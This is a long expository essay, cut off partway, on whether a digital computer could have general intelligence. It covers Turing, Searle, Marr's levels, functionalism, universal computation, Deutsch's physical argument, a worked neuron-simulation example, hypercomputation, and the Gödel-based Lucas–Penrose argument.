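# Whether a Digital Computer Can Have General Intelligence: Substrate Independence, Algorithms and Hardware

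## The question and the ideas it rests on

Whether a digital computer can have general intelligence is a question in computer science and the philosophy of mind. General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across most of the range of cognitive tasks that humans can do, rather than in a single domain such as chess. A digital computer is a machine that changes discrete states step by step under stored instructions. If general intelligence is a kind of information processing, a computer with the right program could have it, and people would need to find that program and build a machine big enough to run it. If general intelligence depends on something else, such as the chemistry of living cells, no program will be enough on a machine of any size.

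The argument is about as old as the computer. William Rapaport's *Will AI Succeed?* (2022) traces the field of artificial intelligence to speculations about "machine intelligence" that Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, began in the early 1940s. The argument has lasted so long partly because the people in it are often answering different questions.

### Four questions

At least four questions go under the one heading:

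1. Could some program on a digital computer behave as a generally intelligent being behaves?
2. Would that behaviour be intelligence, or an imitation of it?
3. Would the computer be conscious, in the sense that it felt like something to be that computer?
4. What stands in the way of such a program, a missing algorithm or too little computing power?

Imagine a program on an ordinary computer that beats good club players at chess and then chats about the game so well that nobody can tell its replies from a person's. Its owner gives it textbooks and a supervisor, and within a month it can keep a boatyard's accounts, though nobody programmed it to do bookkeeping.

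An observer can grant all of this and still deny that the machine understands anything about chess, boats or money. The philosopher John Searle takes roughly this position in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He supposes for the sake of argument that a program's answers are as good as a native speaker's, and concludes that it still understands nothing. Another observer might call the program plainly intelligent but say that it feels nothing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a disagreement about whether that combination is possible: some philosophers hold that a thing without feelings cannot have thoughts about anything, while others see no difficulty in thought without feeling. A third observer might believe that such a program would be both intelligent and conscious, but expect never to meet one because she thinks nobody has any idea how to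 write it.

The word "imitation" fits some parts of the example better than others. Rapaport points out that a program that composes in the style of Bach really does write music, whether or not the music is any good. By the same reasoning, the boatyard program really plays chess, and any books it balances are really balanced. People still dispute whether the program has the understanding that they would normally infer from such performances.

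If no program could produce the behaviour, there would be no algorithm to look for and no reason to ask what stands in the way. But the search for the algorithm could continue even if computers could not understand or be conscious. A machine that merely imitated a bookkeeper would still get the accounts done. Searle did not object to what he called weak AI, the use of computers as a tool for studying the mind. He complained that people usually confuse his question, whether running the right program is by itself enough for understanding, with others such as whether a machine could think.

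All four questions need some standard for "generally intelligent". The AI pioneers Newell and Simon (1975) used human action as their standard in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their Turing Award lecture. On their account, a system with general intelligence can act in any real situation in a way that suits its own ends and adapts to the demands of its surroundings, within some limits of speed and complexity. A program that needed a thousand years to answer a greeting would not qualify. The standard is also much more demanding than the ability to think in some way, which a person might attribute to an insect. Because it doesn't mention feelings or materials, anyone can adopt it without taking a position on consciousness.

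### Computers, algorithms and compute

Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, explained the digital computer by comparing it with a human computer, a clerk who does sums on paper by following a book of rules. The machine has three parts. Its store holds both the numbers and the instructions, so it replaces the clerk's paper and rule book. An executive unit carries out single operations, such as adding two numbers from the store. The control ensures that the machine follows the instructions in the right order. Some instructions make it jump to a different instruction if a certain position in the store contains zero, and otherwise carry on to the next. Jumps let a short program repeat the same steps as many times as needed.

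"Discrete" means that the machine goes from one definite state to another with nothing in between that matters. Turing admitted that no physical machine is strictly like this. Even a light switch passes through intermediate positions, but people ignore them because for most purposes the light is either on or off. Small errors do not grow in a discrete-state machine as they can in other physical systems, where shifting one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. Digital computers are also universal, which means that any of them can run any program, given enough time and memory.

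An algorithm is a finite, exact procedure for turning inputs into outputs. The term covers rules that people write out, such as those for column addition, and learning procedures, such as one by which a program corrects itself after each mistake. Compute is the amount of arithmetic a machine performs. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations, such as additions or multiplications, on numbers in a format that can hold very large and very small values. They use total FLOP to measure how much computation a job requires and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) to measure how fast a machine is.

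Turing worried more about storage than speed. He guessed that a machine could carry on a conversation with about a billion binary digits of memory, roughly six thousand times as much as the Manchester computer of his day had. He thought machines were probably fast enough already, because the parts he compared to nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than real ones.

The substrate is the physical material and machinery in which a process runs, such as neurons or silicon chips. Turing argued that modern digital computers' use of electricity could not be important in theory, because all digital computers are in a sense equivalent and Charles Babbage had planned one in the 1830s that would have worked entirely by wheels and cards. He considered the use of electricity in both brains and computers a superficial similarity, and advised people who wanted a real similarity to look for mathematical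 analogies of function.

### Training a system and running it

Turing estimated that sixty people, each writing a thousand digits of program a day as he did, might write an intelligent program by hand in fifty years if they never had to throw anything away. He proposed instead to write a program for a child's mind, which he hoped would be much simpler, and then educate it. The experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because a person who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a remedy.

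Engineers now call this education "training". A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large table of adjustable numbers. During training, a learning algorithm works through many examples and changes the numbers a little each time, so that the network's outputs move closer to what its makers want. When the trained network runs, it computes an output from a new input without changing those numbers. The boatyard program could have learned bookkeeping either through more training or by keeping notes in its store as it ran.

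"The algorithm" may mean the learning procedure or the procedure that learning produces, and people can have the first without being able to describe the second. Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it. The compute needed to run a mind may also differ from the compute needed to train one. A computer might be fast enough to run a finished mind but much too slow to produce one by training in any reasonable time. Someone who says that computers are not yet powerful enough for general intelligence could mean either running or training, and the evidence for the two claims is different. How fast a brain works is relevant to running. The closest biological equivalent to training is childhood, perhaps together with the evolution that came before it.

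### Task, procedure and machinery

David Marr (1982), who studied vision in both brains and computers, gave the most widely used scheme for separating such matters. He held that fully understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register.

The top level is the task, which Marr called the computational theory. It covers what the device does and why. The cash register adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not change the total, paying for them in two piles should come to the same as paying for them together, and returning an item should cancel its price. Addition is the operation that meets these conditions, whether people write the numbers in Arabic numerals, Roman numerals or binary.

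The middle level is the procedure, which consists of a way of representing the numbers and an algorithm that works on them. A register might use decimal digits and the schoolroom method of starting on the right and carrying. The choice of representation has large effects, as anyone finds who tries to multiply in Roman numerals. At the bottom is the physical machinery. A child with a pencil may be using the very algorithm that the register's transistors carry out, and Marr mentions a computer that plays unbeatable tic-tac-toe and consists of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set. (An earlier scheme, in Marr (1976), *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, had four levels, with an extra one for fitting an algorithm to particular mechanisms.)

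The levels constrain one another, but only loosely. Nerve fibres grow individually and in three dimensions, and a brain has about ten thousand times as many connections as cells. In the computers Marr knew, wires ran more or less in a plane and there were about as many connections as switching elements. Brains therefore suit algorithms that do many things at once, and those computers suited algorithms that take one step at a time. Marr did not think this prevented a computer from doing what a brain does, because a programmer can always rewrite a parallel procedure as a serial one. He was right about what the machine can eventually compute, but the serial version takes longer. A serial machine that has to take ten thousand simultaneous steps one after another must be ten thousand times faster to keep up, so the difference between brain and computer increases the compute needed.

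A missing algorithm and a shortage of compute are therefore harder to separate as obstacles to general intelligence than they look. McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, noted that when a machine can check whether an answer is correct, it can solve the problem by trying all possible answers in order. A computer could find a proof of any provable theorem by testing every string of symbols this way. The algorithm fits on a page, but it is practical only for very short proofs because the number of strings grows so quickly with their length. The claim that the algorithm for general intelligence is missing is best understood to mean that nobody has one efficient enough for machines that exist or could be built.

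### From Turing to Searle

Turing called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to deserve discussion and replaced it with a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. He believed that machines would do well at the test in about fifty years. He accepted that there was something mysterious about consciousness, but he did not think anyone had to solve the mystery before judging whether a machine could do well at the test. In his introduction to a reprint of Turing's paper, Jack Copeland quotes Turing's friend Robin Gandy, who said that Turing intended the paper less as a deep contribution to philosophy than as propaganda to make people take computers seriously as more than calculating engines.

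Five years later McCarthy and colleagues asked for money for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, in a proposal that gave artificial intelligence its name. The workshop would proceed from the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine can simulate it. The word "simulate" left open whether the machine would actually be intelligent. Like Turing, who had called the problem mainly one of programming, they wrote that the major obstacle was "not lack of machine capacity" but people's inability to write programs that made full use of it. They asserted this without an estimate of the storage required, which Turing had given.

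In the 1960s, the philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed a theory of what a mental state is, which neither document contained. In *The nature of mental states*, which he republished in 1975, he proposed that pain is a functional state of the whole organism, not a physical or chemical state of the brain. He imagined a table that lists, for each internal state and each set of sensory inputs, the probability of each next state and each movement. On this view, a mental state is defined by its place in such a table, whatever the organism is made of. Putnam thought this more plausible than the view that pain is a brain state because octopuses surely feel pain, and it would be surprising if their brains and ours shared exactly the same chemical state.

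This is a form of functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it does. Functionalism need not involve computing, even though Putnam wrote the roles down in the kind of table that defines a computer. Computational functionalism is the narrower view that the causal roles that matter are computational, so that running the right computation is enough for a mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two further claims that people tend to merge, that some artificial computation is thought (strong AI) and that all thought is computation (computationalism). Neither implies the other. For example, computers might think by computing even if brains think by some other means.

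Newell and Simon then turned the idea into a hypothesis. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that holds physical patterns, combines them into larger expressions, and has processes that create, change, copy and destroy those expressions. Some expressions stand for things outside the machine, and others for processes it can carry out. They hypothesised that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". A symbol system is a universal computer, so a large enough one can behave intelligently if any program can. The claim of sufficiency therefore amounts to little more than a "yes" to the question about behaviour. The much stronger claim of necessity is that every generally intelligent thing, including people, will turn out on analysis to be a symbol system. This is a claim about brains, and it could be false even if the claim of sufficiency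 is true. Newell and Simon acknowledged that their hypothesis was empirical and might be false.

Searle attacked a different claim, that a computer with the right program literally understands. In his Chinese room thought experiment, he argued that a man could follow such a program by hand and give answers in Chinese without learning any of the language. Searle accepted that machines can think, since he considered brains to be machines and held that anything else with the same causal powers could think too. But he denied that a program is enough to confer those powers. He also accused his opponents of a kind of dualism, because they treated the mind as independent of the brain that produces it. Putnam had already granted that his own hypothesis was compatible with dualism, since a body together with a soul could also satisfy the table, but he did not think this counted against the hypothesis.

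Searle's 1980 argument was about understanding, the capacity of thoughts to be about things, more than feeling. Functionalists have since made the corresponding claim about feeling. In *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis*, Stephen Fitz (2025) treats consciousness as a substrate-independent functional property of computational systems that can perceive their own perceiving. He proposes to study it by placing a network of small predictive models in a simple simulated world, letting them exchange messages, and watching whether a shared model of themselves emerges. Because the paper assumes computational functionalism, even a successful experiment would show only how such a self-model can form, not that the system felt anything.

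## Universal computation and the argument from physics

The best-known argument that a computer could do whatever a brain does combines a mathematical result with a claim about physics. Turing (1936) established the mathematical result in *On Computable Numbers*, which showed how a single machine can run every program.

### One machine that runs every program

A Turing machine is an idealised model of a clerk doing calculations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, it has a finite number of internal states and an endless tape of squares, each of which can hold one symbol. At every step the machine scans one square. A finite table of rules specifies, for its current state and the symbol in that square, what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. One of Turing's first examples has four rules and prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever,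 with a blank square after each. Under its first rule, if the machine is in state 1 on a blank square, it prints 0, moves right and goes to state 2.

A table of rules is a string of symbols, so it can go on a tape. Turing wrote the rule above as "DADDCRDAA;". A D followed by As stands for a state, a D followed by Cs stands for a symbol (a D alone is a blank), and R means "move right". Replacing each letter with a digit turns the rule into 3133253117, and the whole machine into one long number.

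The universal machine begins with the rules of some other machine, M, on its tape. After them comes a record of M's situation, which consists of everything on M's tape, the square M is scanning and the state M is in. The universal machine then repeats four operations:

1. It finds M's state and scanned symbol in the latest record.
2. It searches M's rules for the one that begins with that state and that symbol.
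3. It writes a new record, copying the old one except where the rule demands a change.
4. It goes back to the first operation and uses the new record.

The universal machine's own table is finite and never changes. Changing what is on the tape makes it behave like a different machine. This is why one laptop can keep accounts and play chess, and why a phone can run games written for a 1980s console. Real computers have limited memory, so they are universal only if someone keeps adding more.

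Even a universal machine cannot answer every question. For example, no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine correctly, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a programmer had a tester that could do this. She could write a second program that runs the tester on its own code and then does the opposite of what the tester predicts, running for ever if the prediction is that it will stop and stopping otherwise. The tester's prediction would be wrong either way, so no such tester can exist.

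### Procedures, physical systems and efficiency

The Church–Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can carry out every "effective" method, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) explains as any algorithm that a person could follow by rote. Nobody can prove the thesis, because "effective method" is an informal idea, but the evidence for it is strong. Logicians in the 1930s proposed several quite different definitions of computability that all proved to cover the same functions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* lists no known counterexamples. The thesis does not cover brains, however. Copeland and Shagrir point out in *Physical Computability Theses* that it was about what human computers, like Turing's clerk, could do.

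The physical Church–Turing thesis is about what physical systems do, whether or not they follow instructions. Copeland and Shagrir distinguish three versions. The modest version is that a Turing machine can compute any function that a physical computing device can compute. The bold version is that a universal Turing machine can simulate any finite physical system to any specified accuracy. The super-bold version adds that a Turing machine can answer every question about a system's behaviour, including its whole future, such as whether the solar system is stable. The halting problem shows how the bold version could be true and the super-bold version false, because a computer can simulate another computer for any number of steps and still be unable to tell whether it will ever stop. An argument about brains doesn't need the super-bold version, and it needs the bold version to be true only of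 brains.

The extended Church–Turing thesis adds that the simulation is efficient, meaning roughly that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size. If the time grows as the cube, doubling the system multiplies the time by eight, whereas with exponential growth, adding a single particle may double it. Quantum computers are the main reason to doubt the extended thesis, because they can compute certain functions much faster than any known method for an ordinary computer. They give no reason to doubt the bold thesis, which sets no limit on time.

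### Deutsch's argument

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, applied the bold version to brains. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, he argued that artificial general intelligence must be possible because computation is universal. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A brain is a finite physical system, and everything it does is a physical process.
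2. Given enough time and memory, a universal computer can emulate any finite physical system as finely as anyone wants.
3. So some program would make a computer respond to its inputs as a brain would, as closely as anyone wants.

Human brains produce generally intelligent behaviour, so a program that copied one closely enough would produce it too. Someone who believes that an immaterial soul moves the body will deny that brains produce this behaviour. Most other people accept that they do, and the dispute is mainly about whether such a program would too.

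In the essay, Deutsch presents the universality of computation as a consequence of the known laws of physics, but his technical work was more guarded. Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, restated the Church–Turing thesis as the physical principle that a universal machine operating by finite means can perfectly simulate every finitely realizable physical system. Perfect simulation requires that, for each system, some program makes the machine's outputs statistically indistinguishable from the system's in every possible experiment. An ordinary Turing machine cannot do this for classical physics, because a pendulum can hang at any of a continuum of angles, but a Turing machine has only as many possible finite inputs as there are whole numbers.

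Deutsch then described a universal quantum computer. Its memory consists of what are now called qubits, which can be in blends of 0 and 1 and can be entangled, meaning that their states are linked. He sketched a proof that the machine can come arbitrarily close to any transformation that quantum theory allows on any finite number of qubits. Real objects always interact a little with their surroundings, so he argued that the machine can perfectly simulate any physical system with a finite-dimensional state space, which roughly means a limited number of distinguishable states.

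This established that quantum theory is compatible with the principle. Whether nature obeys the principle, Deutsch wrote, "must remain open" until physicists understand the universe better, but he thought the evidence so far was encouraging. If the theory of black holes is right, a region with surface area A has at most exp(Ac³/4ħG) distinguishable states, where c is the speed of light, ħ is the reduced Planck constant and G is the gravitational constant. For a sphere ten centimetres in radius, about the size of a head, specifying one of these states would take up to about 10⁶⁸ bits. That is an enormous amount of memory, but the principle only requires it to be finite.

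*Why no AGI?*, a post on the blog Conscious Entities, objected that Deutsch's proof was about quantum computers, which go beyond Turing's. The objection is fair, but it matters less than it seems to, because Deutsch also showed that his quantum computer computes exactly the same functions of whole numbers as a Turing machine. A classical computer can simulate a set of qubits by storing one number for every combination of 0s and 1s they could show and updating the whole list at each step. It cannot physically reproduce entanglement, so if a user is free to choose which measurements to make on two entangled outputs, no classical machine can give her outputs with the right correlations. But it can calculate those correlations, which is enough for emulating a brain, because a brain affects the world through nerve signals and chemicals that a list of numbers can describe.

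The difficulty is that the list doubles in length with every qubit. Fifty qubits require about 10¹⁵ numbers, and three hundred require more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. Nobody has proved that a general shortcut is impossible, and shortcuts exist for many systems whose parts are only weakly entangled. If intelligence depended on entanglement across large parts of the brain, the second premise might be true of a classical computer in principle but useless in practice. In the Oxford Martin School essay, Deutsch says that he and most other researchers in quantum computation find such dependence implausible, but he doesn't give their reasons. If they were wrong, engineers could still try to build the emulation on a quantum computer.

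### A neuron in small steps

Some critics object that brains are analog. The voltage across a nerve cell's membrane varies smoothly, whereas a digital computer jumps from one state to the next.

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is a standard simplified model of a nerve cell. Incoming current raises the voltage, and leakage through the membrane lowers it. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the cell fires and the voltage drops back. If V is the voltage above its resting level, the equation between firings is

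τ dV/dt = −V + RI

Here τ is a time that measures how slowly charge leaks away, and RI (resistance times current) is the level towards which the input pushes the voltage. If τ is 10 milliseconds, RI is 20 millivolts and V starts at zero, the exact solution is V = 20(1 − e^(−t/10)), with t in milliseconds. The voltage is 12.6424 millivolts after 10 milliseconds, and the cell fires at 13.863 milliseconds, when the voltage reaches the threshold of 15 millivolts.

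A computer can do without the exact solution, which for more realistic equations usually doesn't exist in any convenient form. It works out how fast the voltage is changing, assumes that this rate holds for a short time, and then works it out again. With steps of one millisecond, the starting rate is (20 − 0)/10, or 2 millivolts per millisecond, so the voltage after the first step is 2 millivolts. The next rate is (20 − 2)/10, or 1.8, which brings the voltage to 3.8. The third step takes it to 5.42. These values are slightly too high because the true rate falls during each step while the computer holds it fixed. Shorter steps leave less time for the error to build up:

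| Length of step | Steps in 10 ms | Voltage at 10 ms | Error | Cell fires at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 10 | 13.026 mV | 0.384 mV | 14 ms |
| 0.1 ms | 100 | 12.679 mV | 0.037 mV | 13.8 ms |
| 0.01 ms | 1,000 | 12.646 mV | 0.0037 mV | 13.86 ms |
| 0.001 ms | 10,000 | 12.6428 mV | 0.00037 mV | 13.863 ms |

Making the steps ten times shorter makes the voltage error about ten times smaller and requires ten times as much arithmetic. With better formulas, the error shrinks faster. A real neuron has thousands of inputs, a branching shape and many kinds of channel in its membrane, so its equations are much longer, but a computer can step through them in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that how close the result comes to the real cell also depends on how the system behaves, how much people know about it, how far they have simplified it and how much computing power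 they have.

The critic is right that the computer never has the exact voltage. But this would be an obstacle to intelligence only if the brain used digits too fine for any finite step to reach. Ordinary analog computers don't depend on such digits. They operate on continuous quantities, but their users measure those quantities only approximately. Theorists have described neural networks that do use exact real numbers for their connection strengths and could in principle compute things that no Turing machine can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two reasons why nobody could build a reliable one. The connections would need unlimited precision, and to set them correctly the builder would already need the uncomputable information that the network was supposed to supply.

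A computer also doesn't need exact inputs to get close to an exact output. It can add two lengths to within about a millimetre if it has each to within a fraction of a millimetre, even if no program could generate all the digits of either. Copeland and Shagrir use this kind of continuity to explain how a function can count as computable over the real numbers although most real numbers are uncomputable.

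### Noise and chaos

Noise weakens the analog objection. Heat jostles the charged particles in and around a neuron, and the channels in its membrane open and close partly at random. If these disturbances move the voltage by a tenth of a millivolt from moment to moment, other cells cannot reliably use differences much smaller than that, such as the 0.0037 millivolt error in the third row of the table.

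Genuine randomness creates a different problem for the bold thesis. Suppose a device monitors a radioactive sample and writes 1 for every second in which an atom decays and 0 for every other second. If it ran forever, it would almost certainly write a sequence that no Turing machine could produce, because there are vastly more infinite sequences than programs. Copeland and Shagrir conclude that the bold thesis is false if the universe permits both genuine randomness and infinite memory.

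This does little to weaken Deutsch's argument. A brain has a finite life, and for any finite sequence there is a program that prints it. An emulation also only has to produce random events with the right probabilities, not the same events that happened in a particular brain. A programmer can do this by using a formula that produces random-looking numbers or by attaching a physical source of noise to the computer.

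Chaos, the rapid growth of small errors, is a more serious obstacle to prediction. Copeland and Shagrir describe an example used by the philosopher Itamar Pitowsky, in which an idealised particle bounces between mirrors inside a square. Any error in its position doubles with each round. To know where the particle is to within half the width of the square after k rounds, an observer has to measure its starting position to an accuracy of 1/2^(k+1). For thirty rounds that is about one part in two billion. The calculation remains fairly easy, since each extra round requires only one more binary digit, but the measurement soon becomes impossible. If brains are chaotic in this way, nobody will ever scan one accurately enough to predict what the person will say a month later.

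But Deutsch's conclusion doesn't depend on predicting what a particular person will do. If one molecule in a woman's brain had been somewhere else this morning, she might be thinking about something different by tonight, but she would be just as intelligent. Likewise, an emulation that diverges from the original brain will still behave intelligently if it follows a course the same brain could have taken. Chaos would be a problem for someone who wanted the emulation to make the same decisions as a particular person for years.

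### Physical processes that no program could follow

These replies all assume that the physics of the brain is computable. If it isn't, shorter steps may not help. A hypercomputer is a device that computes something no Turing machine can, such as whether any given program will halt. The simplest hypothetical one takes one second for its first step, half a second for its second, a quarter for its third, and so on. After two seconds it has completed infinitely many steps, and a user can see whether the program it was running ever stopped. A machine might speed up like this by building ever smaller and faster copies of itself. Newtonian mechanics would allow this, but the copies can't keep shrinking in a world made of atoms.

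A more ingenious proposal relies on general relativity. In certain kinds of spacetime, perhaps near a huge rotating black hole, a computer could run forever while only an hour passed for its user. To find out whether a program halts, she writes down "never halts" before the hour begins and starts the program on the computer. If the program stops, the computer sends her a signal and she corrects her note. At the end of the hour the note is right, whatever the program. Copeland and Shagrir report that, among other difficulties, the signal might destroy the receiver and the computer might need unlimited memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a machine running for an infinite time will break down with probability 1. The brain could not use this method in any case, since it contains no black holes.

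Some other proposals need less exotic surroundings. The mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed in 1981 that the wave equation, which describes vibrations such as sound, can start from computable conditions and produce an uncomputable result. Pitowsky replied that such complicated starting conditions are unlikely to arise naturally, and that physicists never get beyond a few decimal digits anyway. The physicist Tien Kieu proposed a quantum system that would settle into a state encoding whether a given equation has whole-number solutions, a question that no Turing machine can answer for all equations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges the scheme unworkable, partly because it requires infinite precision. The best-known proposal about brains is the physicist Roger Penrose's conjecture that some mathematical insight is uncomputable.

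Copeland and Shagrir conclude that nobody knows whether any version of the physical thesis is true. That is a reasonable conclusion about the universe as a whole, but Deutsch's opponents need to find an uncomputable process in the brain and show that general intelligence depends on it, which nobody has done. The second premise, restricted to brains, therefore seems likely to be true, though it is still an empirical claim about physics, as Deutsch himself insisted. He argued that people can build calculators only because the laws of physics happen to allow objects that add and multiply.

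### What the argument leaves open

Deutsch concludes that a program for general intelligence exists, but his argument doesn't show how to find it. In the Oxford Martin School essay he wrote that nobody in 2012 was any better at programming a general intelligence than Turing would have been. He blamed misconceptions in the field and thought the whole problem was philosophical. Copying a brain might avoid the need for a philosophical breakthrough, but someone would still have to know which details to copy. Modeling a cell as a leaky neuron takes a few arithmetic operations per step, while simulating every particle in it might be beyond any classical computer people could build. Universality doesn't establish which level of detail would be enough.

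The phrase "enough time and memory" also doesn't specify how much of either a computation needs. In *Physics, Philosophy and Quantum Technology*, Deutsch acknowledges a related limit, that the laws of computation cannot explain the hardware because they are the same on all hardware. The theory of computation describes abstract steps and units of memory, and he thinks physicists need a further theory to work out what anyone can build from real atoms and energy.

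Conscious Entities raises a different worry, that a description in terms of atoms leaves out purposes and meanings. No list of atomic arrangements could define "vehicle" or "game", since almost anything can serve as a vehicle. This is true, but a mechanic can copy a particular car without defining "vehicle", and Deutsch only needs to copy a particular brain. The blog also argues that no algorithm could capture recognition, because before applying a rule a person must already recognise the things it applies to. But a neuron doesn't have to recognise anything to follow an equation like the one above. A computer could simulate the neurons of someone recognising a face even if nobody could write down rules for recognising faces.

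Whether the copy would have a mind is a separate question. Deutsch defined simulation by inputs and outputs, so a perfect simulation is a black box that nobody can distinguish from the original by experiment, and any conclusion about it is a conclusion about behaviour. Nor does the ability to simulate a brain show that the brain itself computes. A computer can simulate a planet's orbit as accurately as anyone wants, but few people conclude that the planet computes its orbit. Pigliucci (2013) complains that defenders of strong computationalism invoke the Church–Turing thesis as if it had proved their view mathematically. In *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini treats computationalism as the empirical hypothesis that inner computations explain mental capacities, which has to be tested separately.

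## Claimed proofs that machines cannot match human intelligence

If everything a brain does is computable, some program would behave like a generally intelligent person. Critics have tried to prove that no such program exists, or that nobody could produce it. Some argue from mathematical logic that human mathematicians can do what no program can. Others accept that the program may exist but argue that nobody could find it by training a machine on human behaviour, or that the brain is too complex to model. A valid proof would matter more than any number of failed engineering projects, because it would also apply to methods that nobody has invented yet.

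### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms with rules for deriving further statements, precise enough that a program can check any claimed proof. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, which covers the addition and multiplication of whole numbers. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. The logician Kurt Gödel proved his first incompleteness theorem in 1931. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (Charlesworth, 2019) gives a slightly stronger version, which says that for any consistent formal system that includes Peano arithmetic, there is a statement the system can neither prove nor disprove. By Gödel's second theorem, one such statement is the claim, translated into arithmetic, that the system is consistent.

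The halting problem helps explain why. Suppose a formal system proved only truths, and could prove for every program either that it stops or that it runs for ever. A programmer could then build a halting tester that went through all possible proofs in order until it found one showing whether a given program stops. No halting tester can exist, so there must be some program for which the system proves neither. That program runs for ever, because if it stopped, a record of its steps would be a proof that it did. So it is true that the program never stops, but the system cannot prove it.

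### The Lucas–Penrose argument

The philosopher John Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, used the theorem to argue that minds are not machines. Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In outline it goes like this:

1. Suppose that a machine can establish exactly the truths of arithmetic that a certain mathematician can establish.
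2. The machine follows rules, so its results are the theorems of a formal system.
3. If the system is consistent, Gödel's method produces a statement, G, that is true but that the system cannot prove.
4. The mathematician can see that G is true.
5. So she can establish something that the machine cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

The same reasoning applies to any machine, so Lucas concluded that no machine is equivalent to her mind.

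The argument fails at step 4, because Gödel's method shows only that G is true *if* the system is consistent, and the system can prove that conditional too. Putnam made this reply in 1960, before Lucas had published, and Rapaport lists it as the classic one. To outdo the machine, the mathematician has to know that the system is consistent. Nearly all mathematicians are confident that Peano arithmetic is consistent, because its axioms are few and simple. But the system in the argument is supposed to capture everything she could ever accept about arithmetic, and it might be billions of lines long. Charlesworth compares the two cases to chess, where the rules guarantee that two pieces never share a square after a legal move, but don't guarantee that players never make mistakes.

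Even experts can be wrong about whether their own principles are consistent. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from what he took to be laws of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that they led to a contradiction.

There is also plenty of evidence that people are inconsistent. Charlesworth cites experiments in which a third of the participants misjudged magnitudes by about 30,000 per cent, and notes that Turing, Gödel and Einstein all made mathematical errors in their research. In standard logic, a system with a single contradiction can prove anything. If it proves A, it also proves "A or 0 = 1", and if it also proves that A is false, it can conclude that 0 = 1. A mathematician who holds two contradictory beliefs doesn't conclude that 0 = 1. She finds the mistake or carries on without noticing it. This suggests that the theorems of a formal system are a poor description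 of what she believes.

Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct such slips, so the argument should be about what they could establish in principle. This answers the objection about slips, but an ideal mathematician would still have to know that her methods were consistent. Penrose concluded in 1994 that mathematicians do not use an algorithm that they can know to be sound, meaning that it proves only truths. They might still use a sound algorithm without being able to know that it is sound. Penrose thought this very unlikely and gave a further argument against it, which assumed that mathematicians know their own methods to be sound. David Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, showed that this assumption leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not the mind is a machine, so the natural response is to give it up.

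Turing had already explained why fallibility matters in a 1951 talk, which Rapaport quotes. He accepted that a mathematician would sometimes find an answer where a machine failed to give one. But he added that mathematicians make mistakes, and he believed this was an unavoidable consequence of their power to find entirely new methods. A machine could have the same power, with the same risk of mistakes. A computer that simulated a brain would follow exact rules in updating each neuron, but the sentences it produced could be guesses, and some would contradict others. Gödel's theorem limits what a consistent system can prove, but it doesn't prevent a fallible machine from judging that G is true and saying so.

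Gödel drew a weaker conclusion than Lucas. In a 1951 lecture to the American Mathematical Society, he argued that either no program can accurately simulate the human mind, or there is a true statement of arithmetic that the human mind can never establish, or both. He was inclined to believe the first, but he didn't claim to have proved it. Someone who thinks the mind is a computer can accept the second, since it is hardly surprising that people have limits. Charlesworth objects that even Gödel's conclusion depends on treating human reasoners as infallible and as reasoning only by formal rules.

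The philosopher Aaron Sloman, whom Rapaport quotes, makes a related claim about intuition that doesn't rely on Gödel. He doubts that digital computers can reproduce some kinds of spatial insight. He asks, for example, how the numbers of corners, edges and faces of a flat-sided solid change when someone slices off one corner. Most people can picture the cut. If three edges meet at the corner, as on a cube, the solid loses one corner and gains three, and it also gains three edges and one face. Rapaport answers that a program has to reach the results of the insight but may use another method. He adds that most logicians think Lucas and Penrose are wrong.

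### Quantum processes in microtubules

Penrose believed that the argument was sound, so he looked for something in the brain that no computer could simulate. Known physics seemed to offer nothing suitable, and he turned to an unsolved problem in quantum theory. A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of several states, but an observer only ever finds it in one of them. Penrose proposed that a superposition collapses by itself after a time of roughly

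τ ≈ ħ/E

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant and E measures the gravitational energy of the difference between the superposed arrangements of matter. Superpositions of large objects therefore collapse almost at once, while a single electron can stay in superposition for a very long time. Penrose also conjectured that no program could calculate which state a collapse would produce. In the 1990s he and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that these collapses occur in microtubules, the hollow protein tubes that stiffen cells and act as tracks for moving material within the cell.

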